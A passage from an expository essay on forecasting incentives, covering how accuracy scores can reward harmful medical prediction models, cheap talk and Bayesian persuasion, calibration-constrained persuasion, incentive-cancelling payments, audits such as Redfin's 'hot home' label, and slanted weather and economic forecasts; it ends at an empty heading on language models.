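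Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model accurate if it is good at ranking patients, which they measure by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the change, 60% of survivors had the higher forecast and 60% of those who died had the lower one, which gave an area of 0.60. Afterwards the shares were 75% and 67%, and the area rose to 0.71. The model looks better because 20 more patients died, all from the group with the lower forecast.

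The reverse can happen when a model helps. Suppose another model assesses 200 untreated patients and forecasts a 40% risk of heart attack for 100 of them and 20% for the other 100. Doctors treat the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 25%.

| How doctors use the model | Outcome among 200 patients | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with poor forecasts | Survivors fall from 100 to 80 | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.240 to 0.220 |
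| Treat patients at high risk of a heart attack | Heart attacks fall from 60 to 45 | Falls from 0.62 to 0.54 | Falls from 0.200 to 0.185 |

The area under the curve moves in the wrong direction in both cases, and the Brier score improves in both, so neither measure distinguishes the harmful use from the helpful one. The outcomes do distinguish them, and a reward based on the number of survivors would have fallen as soon as the hospital changed its policy.

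Calibration at least shows that something has changed. After the hospital's new policy, only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Doctors either did not change treatment or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore mean that using the model is saving lives or causing deaths.

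The proofs cover a simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, harmful uses raised the area under the curve by more than 0.1 in some cases.

Retraining can hide the harm. If the hospital updates its model on the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%. The model is calibrated again, its Brier score improves to 0.200, and doctors seem to have even better grounds for withholding treatment. The new forecast is a fixed point, so it is honest by that standard. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop for a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In its illustration, a model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, below the 10% needed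 to qualify for the machine. They die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts when no machine-learning model is involved. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients who die because doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This resembles the consequence-invariant training proposed for oracles, and it leaves the model with less data to learn from.

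The hospital would do better to forecast survival both with and without radiotherapy. In the example, treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones. If the hospital treated only the fast-growing tumours, 100 patients would survive, as before, and half of patients would avoid the side effects. The original model couldn't have led doctors to this policy, however accurate it was, because it forecast survival only for patients who received treatment.

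Forecasts of this kind require data from randomised trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing survival before and after deployment could mislead, since other aspects of care may also have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials, but warn that they can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

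## When the forecaster's interests differ from the user's

If a sprinkler company pays a forecaster for every night a grower protects his crop, her pay depends on his decision but rewards her for serving the company's interests, not his. Many real forecasters are in a similar position. A property website that predicts which homes will sell quickly, or a travel site that predicts fares, may earn more if its customers buy. How much users can learn from such forecasts depends on what stops the forecaster from lying and whether users take her motives into account.

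### What a biased adviser can convey

Suppose a field needs between 0 and 100 kilograms of fertiliser, with every amount equally likely. An adviser who works for the manufacturer knows the right amount but wants the grower to use 10 kilograms more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount used and the amount that person wants. The grower knows about the adviser's bias, and the adviser faces no penalty for lying. Economists call this situation cheap talk.

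If the grower believed her figures, she would add 10 to each of them. If he learned to subtract 10, she would add 20, so he can never rely on an exact figure. But she can credibly tell him whether the field needs less or more than 30 kilograms. He then uses the middle of the range she indicates, which is 15 kilograms for "less" and 65 for "more". If the field needs 25, she would like him to use 35, so she truthfully says "less" because 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is.

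*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that in every equilibrium, the expert reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several sizes of bias.

| Extra fertiliser the adviser wants | Ranges she can credibly report | Grower's typical error |
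|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | Exact amount | 0 kg |
| 5 kg | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 12.6 kg |
| 10 kg | 0–30, 30–100 | 17.6 kg |
| 25 kg or more | None | 28.9 kg |

Each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so her advice is vaguest for the fields that need the most fertiliser. This vagueness hurts the adviser too. With a bias of 10, her average loss is about 408, but it would be 100 if she could commit to reporting the exact amount.

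An unreliable channel can help people communicate. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes Roger Myerson's example of a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. She sends it in only one of two situations. If it doesn't arrive, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or she never sent it, so he reacts less sharply than he would to a definite "no". This lets them communicate when they couldn't with a reliable messenger. The paper also shows that, in the fertiliser model, a little noise can make both sides better off for almost every size of bias.

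The sprinkler company's forecaster is in a worse position than the fertiliser adviser, because she wants the grower to turn the sprinklers on every night, whatever the weather. If one forecast made him more likely to do so than the others, she would always give it, and he would learn nothing from it. In a valley where frost comes on one night in ten, he would then never turn them on. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, describe this as a well-known result for any seller who cares only about making the sale and whose customer wouldn't buy without further information.

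### Calibrated forecasts can still be slanted

The grower could keep records and dismiss the forecaster if her probabilities didn't match the frequencies. This would stop her from saying 25% every night, but it wouldn't make her tell him everything she knows.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the problem with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

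If the prosecutor investigated nothing, the judge would acquit everyone. If he established the truth in every case, she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

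The prosecutor's results amount to perfectly calibrated forecasts of 50% and 0%. No calibrated forecaster could get more convictions. Calibrated forecasts have to average 30%, the overall rate of guilt, so at most 60% of them can be 50% or higher.

The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor has done, but his evidence is still no use to her. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, the best investigation for the prosecutor leaves the judge certain when she takes the action he likes least, and indifferent between two actions whenever she is uncertain. In the courtroom example, he adds innocent defendants to the group she convicts until one more would lead her to acquit the whole group.

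The sprinkler company's forecaster can do the same. Suppose she knows for certain from her instruments whether frost is coming. In every hundred nights, she forecasts 20% for the ten frosty nights and 40 of the mild ones, and 0% for the other 50. If the grower protects at exactly 20%, it costs him an average of 10 a night, the same as never protecting. With her full information, his average cost would have been 2. Her Brier score of 0.08 is slightly better than the 0.09 for a constant forecast of 10%, so she would look mildly skilful even on an accuracy score.

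This kind of persuasion works only if the prosecutor can't hide or alter the result. If he could, he would claim that every defendant belonged in the incriminated group, and the judge would stop believing him. Requiring a forecaster to be calibrated constrains her in a similar way, because she can't give the same high forecast to too many cases.

### What a small allowance for error buys

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so users have to tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a self-interested forecaster would use that tolerance. They cap her expected calibration error and assume that users take her forecasts at face value as long as she stays within the cap.

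In the courtroom example, with an allowance of 5 percentage points, the prosecutor can add ten more innocent defendants to the group he labels 50%. The group's true rate of guilt falls to 43%, but the judge still convicts.

| Forecasts of guilt | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 70 |
| 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60 | 70 |
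| 50% for 70, 0% for 30 (average error 5 points) | 70 | 60 |
| 50% for everyone (average error 20 points) | 100 | 30 |

Each point of allowed error buys the prosecutor two more convictions. With any error at all, the judge would do better to ignore him.

The judge has only two actions, and the prosecutor always prefers the same one, so he gains only by overstating. Feng and Tang prove more generally that a forecaster whose payoff depends only on the forecast has at least one best strategy that overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and stays perfectly calibrated in between, although either outer range may be empty.

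To see why, suppose the forecaster earns *U*(*p*) when she forecasts *p*. If a middle forecast earned more than the average payoff of two forecasts on either side of it, she could merge those two groups of cases and give them all the middle forecast without increasing her calibration error. The payoffs of the forecasts she ends up using must therefore lie on a curve that bends upwards. On such a curve, the payoff rises fastest at the top end and falls fastest at the bottom end. Exaggerating by one point uses the same amount of the allowance anywhere, so she exaggerates where it earns the most, either upwards at the top or downwards at the bottom.

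Suppose a stockbroker earns a commission whenever her client trades. He buys a share if she forecasts at least an 80% chance that it will rise, and sells if she forecasts at most 20%. The true chance is 70% for half the shares and 30% for the others, so calibrated forecasts would never lead him to trade. But if her forecasts are allowed to be off by 10 points, she can say 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, and he will trade every time.

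Feng and Tang suggest that their result also explains why neural networks often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. This seems doubtful. They treat the training loss as the forecaster's payoff, but standard losses depend on the outcome as well as the forecast, and the expected logarithmic score is best when the forecast matches the true probability. They acknowledge that their assumption may not cover every loss used in training.

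They also found that users can sometimes gain from a larger allowance for calibration error. Suppose a seller forecasts the chance that each product will suit a customer. He makes a small purchase if the forecast is at least 50% and a large one if it is at least 70%. The seller earns 1 from a small purchase and 3 from a large one. Half the products have a 31% chance of suiting him and half have a 69% chance. A perfectly calibrated seller can never forecast 70%, so she forecasts 50% for everything and he learns nothing. If her forecasts may be off by half a percentage point on average, she earns more by forecasting 70% for the better products and 31% for the others. The customer then knows which products to avoid, although the forecasts for the rest are one point too high.

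### When the user sees through the forecaster

Feng and Tang's users trust the forecasts, while the customers in Guo and Shmaya's model work out what the seller would gain by exaggerating. They can't see the platform's algorithm, but they know that miscalibration costs it something, such as damage to its reputation. The cost is

*λ* × average distance between the stated and the true probabilities

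and a sale is worth 1 to the platform. In one example, a quarter of the products suit the customer, who is willing to buy if the chance is at least 50%. If the platform could bind itself to be calibrated, it would recommend all the good products and an equal number of bad ones, giving each a 50% chance. It would then sell half of its products.

Without that commitment, the platform is tempted to recommend a few more bad products. Each extra recommendation adds half a unit of miscalibration, for a penalty of *λ*/2. If *λ* is 1 and customers always follow recommendations, the platform gains 1 and loses 0.5 each time, so it would keep adding bad products until nobody believed it. In the calibrated equilibrium that is best for the platform, customers therefore buy only half the time after a recommendation, so the gain from an extra one doesn't exceed the penalty. Once *λ* reaches 2, customers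 can buy every time.

In another equilibrium, the platform says 100% when the true chance is 50%. Customers know that "100%" means a 50% chance, and they always buy. The platform sells twice as much as in the calibrated equilibrium but pays for the exaggeration, so its profit is the same.

A platform that faces a small penalty for miscalibration may also make stronger claims about fewer products. In Guo and Shmaya's main example, good products are worth 1 to the customer, poor ones −1 and bad ones −2. When the penalty is high, the platform recommends three quarters of its products and truthfully says that half of these are good and half are poor. When the penalty is low, it recommends only five eighths and says that 60% are good, 20% poor and 20% bad. A poor product differs more from the second description than from the first, so including one adds a penalty of 0.8*λ* instead of 0.5*λ*. Guo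 and Shmaya compare this with Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings. The standard is so high that two guests whose bookings were cancelled would have good reason to doubt the label.

A higher cost of miscalibration raises the platform's profit in its best equilibrium, because customers trust it more, but it doesn't benefit the customers. When they buy, they are indifferent between buying and not buying, so they gain no more than if they had ignored the platform. In earlier models of costly lying, a high enough cost forces the seller to reveal everything, because the seller has to name the exact state of the product and can avoid lying only by disclosing it. A seller who may state probabilities can be truthful without revealing everything.

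### What decision calibration still guarantees

In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider a sender whose forecasts must satisfy decision calibration, a weaker condition than full calibration. Forecasts must be unbiased only within each group of cases where a given user takes the same action. If the grower protects on 50 nights, for example, the average forecast for those nights must match how often frost occurred, but the individual forecasts need not be right.

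The sender doesn't know the true probabilities and has to learn from past data. Tang and colleagues' algorithm treats this as a game between two players. One player chooses the forecasts that are best for the sender after penalties for bias, and the other raises the penalties wherever the bias is worst. The average of the forecasts over many rounds is close to the best the sender could achieve under the condition. The amount of data required doesn't depend on how many situations the model might encounter. With a single user, the sender does about as well as one who knows the true probabilities and chooses from the same class of forecasts.

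The user is guaranteed low swap regret, which is the most he could gain by a rule such as "whenever the forecast leads me to protect, leave the sprinklers off instead". If the decision calibration error is at most *ε*, the swap regret is at most

2*L*|*A*|*ε*

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *L* measures how strongly the user's payoff depends on the outcome. For the judge, |*A*| is 2 and *L* is 1. With an error of 0.01, she could therefore gain at most 4 correct verdicts per 100 by changing how she responds. Since one possible rule is to take the same action every time, she also can't lose more than this by trusting the forecasts instead of ignoring them.

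This protects her, but it doesn't ensure that the forecasts give her any information. The prosecutor's forecasts of 50% and 0% pass with no error, as does a constant forecast of 30%. In both cases she gets 70 verdicts right and has no swap regret, because the guarantee compares her only with someone who sees the same forecasts.

Tang and colleagues consider public-spirited senders as well as selfish ones. A government agency might want its forecasts of growing conditions to lead farmers to plant a variety of crops, and an electricity company might want people to save power when the grid is under stress. Their algorithm works the same way whatever the sender's purpose, so whether users should welcome it depends on who chooses that purpose.

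### Cancelling the forecaster's stake

One defence is to change what the forecaster earns. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the chance of rain. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would like her to choose the hall. Boutilier's solution is to pay him

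proper score − his benefit from the decision she makes

The user can pay the forecaster a proper score minus the benefit he gets from the user's decision. He still receives the benefit itself, so the two cancel and he is left with the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty his best policy has this form.

Suppose the sprinkler company pays its forecaster 5 for each night the grower protects, and the grower pays her minus 100 times the Brier score. She believes the chance of frost is 10%. An honest forecast earns her −9 on average. A forecast just above 20% leads the grower to protect and earns her about −10 from him and 5 from the company, so she exaggerates. If the grower deducts 5 from her pay whenever he protects, exaggerating earns her about −10 in total, so she does better to forecast 10%.

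He doesn't have to tell her his decision threshold in advance, since he can make the deduction after he has decided. But he needs to know the size of her commission. If it is 6 and he deducts 5, she still gains 1 by getting him to protect. The Brier penalty for moving her forecast by *d* is 100*d*², so she will exaggerate whenever her belief is less than 10 percentage points below his threshold. Making the score a hundred times larger would shrink that range to 1 point, and a wrong decision within it would cost him at most 1. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and suggests making the penalty for misreporting steepest around the user's thresholds, because lies elsewhere don't change the decision.

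The forecaster may also refuse the contract. The grower may have to pay her as much as the decision could ever be worth to her to be sure that she takes part, whatever she expects him to do without her. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to choose experts whose interests are close to their own or whose stakes are small. Hiring several biased experts in a market makes the problem worse, because the subsidy appears to grow in proportion to their number. The scheme also assumes that the decision maker sees the outcome whatever he decides, which holds for rain and frost but not for the yield of a crop he didn't plant.

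### Competition between biased advisers

Another defence is to hear from someone with the opposite interest, but this fails if both advisers can say anything without penalty. Suppose a rival forecaster earns a commission for every night the grower leaves his sprinklers off. One forecaster then gains what the other loses from his decision, on frosty and mild nights alike. In any equilibrium, the grower must therefore be as likely to protect on a mild night as on a frosty one. If he were more likely to protect on frosty nights, the first forecaster could say on mild nights what she says on frosty ones. She would gain by this unless the rival had a reply that kept the chance of protection down to its mild-night level. But the rival would then use that reply on frosty nights too, so protection would be no more likely on those nights.

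Competition works much better when the advisers have to produce evidence. In the example of the 60 defendants with a 50% chance of guilt, suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests, which she must also report in full. She could choose one that proves a few defendants guilty and leaves the others' chance of guilt slightly below 50%, so that the judge acquits nearly everyone. The prosecutor would then want another test to bring some of the others back up to 50%. As long as any defendant's guilt remains uncertain, one side gains from a further test, so the process can stop only when the judge knows the truth.

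This argument holds only if the two sides have opposed interests and each can order any test and add it to what the other has found. A second prosecutor would be content with the group at 50% and add nothing. A defence lawyer with no money for tests couldn't challenge that figure. Commercial forecasting often has no equivalent of the defence lawyer. For example, two property websites that both profit from quick sales are more like two prosecutors.

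A user without a rival adviser can try to be harder to persuade. If the judge could commit herself to convict only when the chance of guilt is at least 90%, the prosecutor could add only about three innocent defendants to the 30 guilty ones, and she would reach the right verdict in about 97 cases out of 100. A judge willing to convict at a 30% chance would get no evidence, because she would convict everyone without it. This illustrates Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding that closer agreement between the two sides can reduce communication, the reverse of what happens with cheap talk. The judge's commitment is hard to keep, because if the prosecutor brings her a group with a 60% chance of guilt anyway, convicting them is the better choice.

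### What an audit can find

Guo and Shmaya did their own audit of the "hot home" label that the property website Redfin gives some listings. Redfin defines a hot home as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018 and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer within that time. Chance couldn't plausibly explain a gap of that size. They could test the label without access to the algorithm because the claim was clear, the outcome was visible and there were many cases.

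Small slants are much harder to detect. Suppose a forecaster says 20% when the true chance of frost is 18%. Over 1,600 such forecasts, luck alone would typically move the observed frequency of frost about 1 percentage point away from 18%, so the 2-point gap would be only moderate evidence against her. A single orchard would take decades to collect that many forecasts. The allowance in Feng and Tang's model is therefore realistic, and it helps most when a forecaster can exaggerate exactly where it changes decisions.

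The prosecutor and the sprinkler company's forecaster would also pass a calibration audit, because their 50% and 20% match the actual frequencies. An auditor could look for forecasts that bunch exactly at the users' decision threshold, where a persuader wants them. Bunching is only a warning sign, because it could also reflect what the forecaster knows. A better check is to give the same instruments or data to someone with no stake in the decision and compare the two sets of forecasts. If the independent forecaster can separate frosty nights from mild ones among those the first forecaster put at 20%, the first forecaster either missed the difference or chose not to report it.

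## Slanted forecasts in weather and economics

An audit can show that a forecaster's probabilities don't match how often the events happened, as one did for Redfin's hot homes, but it can't show why. Researchers rarely know what real forecasters privately believed or how their employers rewarded them, so they have to infer the reasons from the errors.

### Rain on The Weather Channel

The best-known case is The Weather Channel, an American television network and website. For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) collected 169,163 of its forecasts of rain or snow for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel gave a 20% chance for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

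Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces an article by the statistician Nate Silver that blames the audience for the bias towards rain. Viewers don't mind if forecast rain never comes, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, suggested that an unbiased rain forecast would have caused it trouble. On this account, forecasters raise low probabilities of rain to avoid angering viewers. The pattern fits fairly well, since the overstatement was worst at low probabilities and in the warm months, when people plan picnics.

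But Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, describe a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters didn't enter probabilities themselves. They chose a description, such as "isolated thunder", and a program changed the probabilities as little as possible to match it. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent, much as a model trained on a single decision treats forecasts on the same side of its threshold. The eight-day forecasts, which staff rarely edited, were also too high by about 5 percentage points on average, as much as the same-day ones. The bias therefore doesn't prove that anyone was trying to please viewers.

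A much larger study found that most of the average bias had disappeared a few years later. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The table compares the channel's average stated chance of rain with how often it rained.

| Days ahead | Season | 2004–06: stated | 2004–06: observed | 2008–10: stated | 2008–10: observed |
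|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warm | 26.2% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| 1 | Cool | 22.9% | 21.5% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | Warm | 24.8% | 20.3% | 19.2% | 21.8% |
| 3 | Cool | 23.7% | 21.6% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| 8 | Warm | 29.6% | 20.5% | 24.9% | 22.1% |
| 8 | Cool | 24.3% | 21.7% | 23.9% | 21.6% |

Individual probabilities could still be well off. *What's the chance of rain?* uses the same data to show that in California and Nevada, when the next-day forecast was 20%, it rained only 7% of the time in the warm season and 13% in the cool season.

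In his 2012 book, quoted by a reader on Econlib, Silver goes further and says that most commercial forecasts lean towards rain, "probably deliberately so". The larger study doesn't support this as a general rule, because CustomWeather, the other commercial provider it covered, understated the chance of rain on average at every range from one to 14 days.

There is better evidence that the channel also catered to its audience by avoiding forecasts of 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that it did so intentionally, because it believed people would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. The motive therefore comes from an account of the company's policy and doesn't have to be inferred from the forecast errors. In the earlier data, the channel's eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. A 50% chance is a strong statement where it rains on about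 one day in five, and the policy made the forecasts worse.

### What false alarms cost

A forecaster who exaggerates to avoid blame for a miss will raise more false alarms, and people may stop listening. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this on students who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night carried a $5,000 penalty, so the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. Most students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold that differed between groups. Half of those with advice also saw the probability of freezing.

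| Program recommends salting from | False alarms among its recommendations | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Agreement with the advice, compared with students who didn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3 | 5% higher |
| 20% | 64% | 2.6 | 16% higher |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | 17% higher |
| 40% | 53% | 2.8 | The same |

The program that warned too readily influenced students less than the one with the correct threshold. It also led to worse decisions, by about half a standard deviation, but that difference combines the effects of worse advice and lower trust. Even students who trusted the program completely would have lost money. The drop in students' agreement with the program is better evidence that false alarms reduce trust.

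Reducing false alarms below the best rule's level didn't help. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. At 40%, students trusted the program slightly more, but their decisions no longer matched its advice more often than expected by chance, perhaps because it had missed too many freezing nights. Showing the probability next to the advice worked better, cutting the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991 when the threshold was 20%.

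Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with bare recommendations over 100 rounds of a similar game. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The average chance of a loss was 50%, so without a forecast players did best to take the risk, and a forecast was useful mainly when it favoured paying. When it did, players paid in 62% of rounds if they saw only a recommendation and in 88% if they saw the probability. When the forecast favoured taking the risk, players followed it slightly more often if they saw only a recommendation (86%) than if they saw the probability (81%).

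Wrong forecasts seem to explain part of the difference. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that a player would follow a forecast favoring a departure from the usual action by about 5% if players saw probabilities and 9% if they saw only recommendations. If a player started out following 80% of such forecasts, ten errors would reduce this to about 70% with probabilities and 61% with recommendations. These errors include both false alarms and losses that came after an all-clear. Players also learned to follow forecasts more as the game went on, which offset some of this effect. In a second experiment, explaining how the program arrived at its recommendations did little to help.

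Both experiments used students playing for small sums, so the results may not apply to hurricane warnings. But they suggest that a forecaster who worries about misses should state an honest probability and explain why a small risk justifies action. If she inflates the probability instead, she raises more false alarms and withholds the information that helps people tolerate them.

### When one error costs more than the other

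Economists usually forecast growth or inflation as a single number, which gives an honest forecaster a problem that a probability forecaster doesn't have. She has to choose one number from a range of possible outcomes, and the best choice depends on what errors cost. Suppose that each point by which the forecast is too low costs *a*, and each point by which it is too high costs *b*. Raising the forecast slightly saves *a* if the outcome is above it and costs *b* if the outcome is below it. At the best forecast, the two effects balance:

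*a* × P(outcome above forecast) = *b* × P(outcome below forecast)

and so

P(outcome below forecast) = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, the value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. If the two errors cost the same, it is the median. The grower lost 9 on each missing box and 1 on each spare one, so the best forecast was the number of boxes that would be enough nine times out of ten.

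Suppose a finance ministry expects growth of 3%, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If growth falls short of the forecast, the ministry has to cut spending in a hurry, so an overestimate does three times as much harm as an underestimate of the same size. The ministry should therefore forecast about 1.65%, the value that growth has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Growth will then beat the forecast three years out of four, and an outsider who assumes the ministry is forecasting the average will conclude it is too pessimistic.

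Granger studied this kind of asymmetric loss in 1969. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, considered uncertainty that changes over time. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 4 points, the best forecast falls to 0.3%, although expected growth is still 3%. The ministry could avoid misleading anyone by publishing the whole distribution or saying that its number is cautious.

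### Bias or error in economic forecasts

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked whether asymmetric loss could explain professional economists' errors. They used forecasts of US output growth, not adjusted for inflation, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of the 108 forecasters with at least 20 quarters of forecasts, 90 predicted too little growth on average, and the typical shortfall was 0.6 percentage points a year. A standard test rejected unbiasedness for 29 of them.

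Elliott and colleagues then supposed that each forecaster's loss was the squared error multiplied by *α* when the forecast was too low and by 1 − *α* when it was too high. They estimated *α* from the forecasts, in the simplest version as the share of the total error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If a forecaster's underestimates add up to 60 points and her overestimates to 40, *α* is 0.4, which implies that she considers an overestimate 1.5 times as bad as an underestimate of the same size. Once they allowed for such preferences, they rejected rationality for only about 5% of the forecasters, no more than chance would produce, and most forecasters needed only a modest asymmetry to pass the test.

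This doesn't show that the economists slanted their forecasts on purpose, because some value of *α* will fit any average error, whether it came from caution or from a bad model. The test can reject rationality only by using further information, such as whether past growth predicts the errors after adjusting for the asymmetry. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that it has little power to do so with so few forecasts from each person. They also prove that the standard tests can't separate the two explanations. A rational forecaster can fail those tests if errors in one direction are worse for her than errors in the other, and the same asymmetry can offset a careless forecaster's mistakes so that she passes.

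Wang and Lee (2012), in *Asymmetric Loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, later applied the method to the survey's median forecasts and the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. Over the full period, which began in 1968 for the shortest forecasts, most estimates of *α* were near one half and the asymmetry was mostly not significant. Within ten-year windows, the asymmetry was often significant, but its direction changed. Forecasts of growth were consistently too low in the 1990s, and forecasts of inflation were too high in the 1980s and 1990s.

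Wang and Lee attribute this to caution that varied over time. They cite a 2008 study in which Capistrán inferred that the Federal Reserve considered high inflation the worse error after Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979, and low inflation the worse one before that. This fits Volcker's priority of bringing inflation down. But economists who were slow to notice that inflation was falling would also have forecast too much of it for years. Wang and Lee also found more asymmetry in the growth forecasts when they compared them with heavily revised data, which the forecasters could not have seen. To tell caution from error, researchers would need independent evidence of the consequences that mistakes had for the forecasters.

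### Reputation and contests

A forecaster's career may depend more on how clever she looks than on her errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared two versions of this incentive in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*.

In one, the forecaster wants clients to think she is well informed. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, her own research points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she gives that forecast, clients who believe she is honest will work out that her research pointed to 4%, and they will judge her by how close that was to the actual figure. She expects the actual figure to be 3%, so she would rather they thought her research had pointed to 3%. She therefore makes a conservative forecast of 2.5%, shaded towards what everyone already expected.

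Shading a forecast works only on trusting clients. If clients understand a forecaster's incentive, she can't convey an exact figure. In equilibrium her forecasts are vague but not shaded, like those of the fertiliser adviser who could credibly report only a range.

In the other version, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest. Suppose ten economists all believe there is a 60% chance that growth will be 2% and a 40% chance that it will be 4%. If nine of them forecast 2%, the tenth has a 6% chance of winning if she does the same, with ties broken at random, and a 40% chance if she forecasts 4%. The contest therefore rewards her for differing from the others. When economists have different private information, they exaggerate it for the same reason.

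Most of the field evidence is about exaggeration. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied two decades of forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, which publishes forecasters' names. The consensus was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many departed from it substantially year after year. These departures varied between industries roughly as one would expect if some employers valued publicity more than others. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more extreme and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established.

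Both patterns fit strategic forecasting, but neither study observed what the economists privately believed. Firms in different industries may use different models, and an established economist may be too confident in her own model. Reputation is a weaker explanation for the errors that Elliott and colleagues studied, because participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters are anonymous. Reputation could still matter if participants send the survey the same numbers they give their clients.

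### Cautious reports under a proper score

A forecaster can still have a reason to slant her forecast under a proper score, because honesty is sure to be her best strategy only if she cares solely about her average payment. Most people are risk-averse and would accept a lower average for a steadier income. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that for a yes-or-no event, a risk-averse forecaster moves her forecast towards 50% under any of the usual proper scores. A bold forecast pays well if she is right and badly if she is wrong, while a forecast of 50% pays the same either way.

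For the logarithmic score and a common model of risk aversion, they give an exact formula, which is simplest in log-odds:

log-odds of the report = log-odds of the belief ÷ (1 + *rb*)

Here *r* measures the forecaster's aversion to risk and *b* is the money she receives per unit of score. If *rb* is 1, she reports a 25% chance of frost when she believes it is 10%, and 75% when she believes it is 90%. The original grower, whose threshold is 20%, would then turn on his sprinklers on a night when she believes the chance is 10%, and pay 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

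The result is a theorem about incentives, and finding forecast errors that match it doesn't show that risk aversion caused them. In the larger rain study, for instance, when The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day in the warm season, it rained 84% of the time. Together with the overstated 20% forecasts in California and Nevada, this looks like shading probabilities towards the middle, but the forecasting software could also have produced the pattern.

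Smaller payments reduce the shading in this model. If the payments were a tenth as large, the forecaster would report about 12% instead of 25%, but she would also have less reason to study her instruments. Another remedy is to pay her in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, with more tickets for a better score. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, even a risk-averse forecaster wants the best chance of winning, which she gets by reporting what she believes.

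## Language models rewarded for forecasts, answers and decisions

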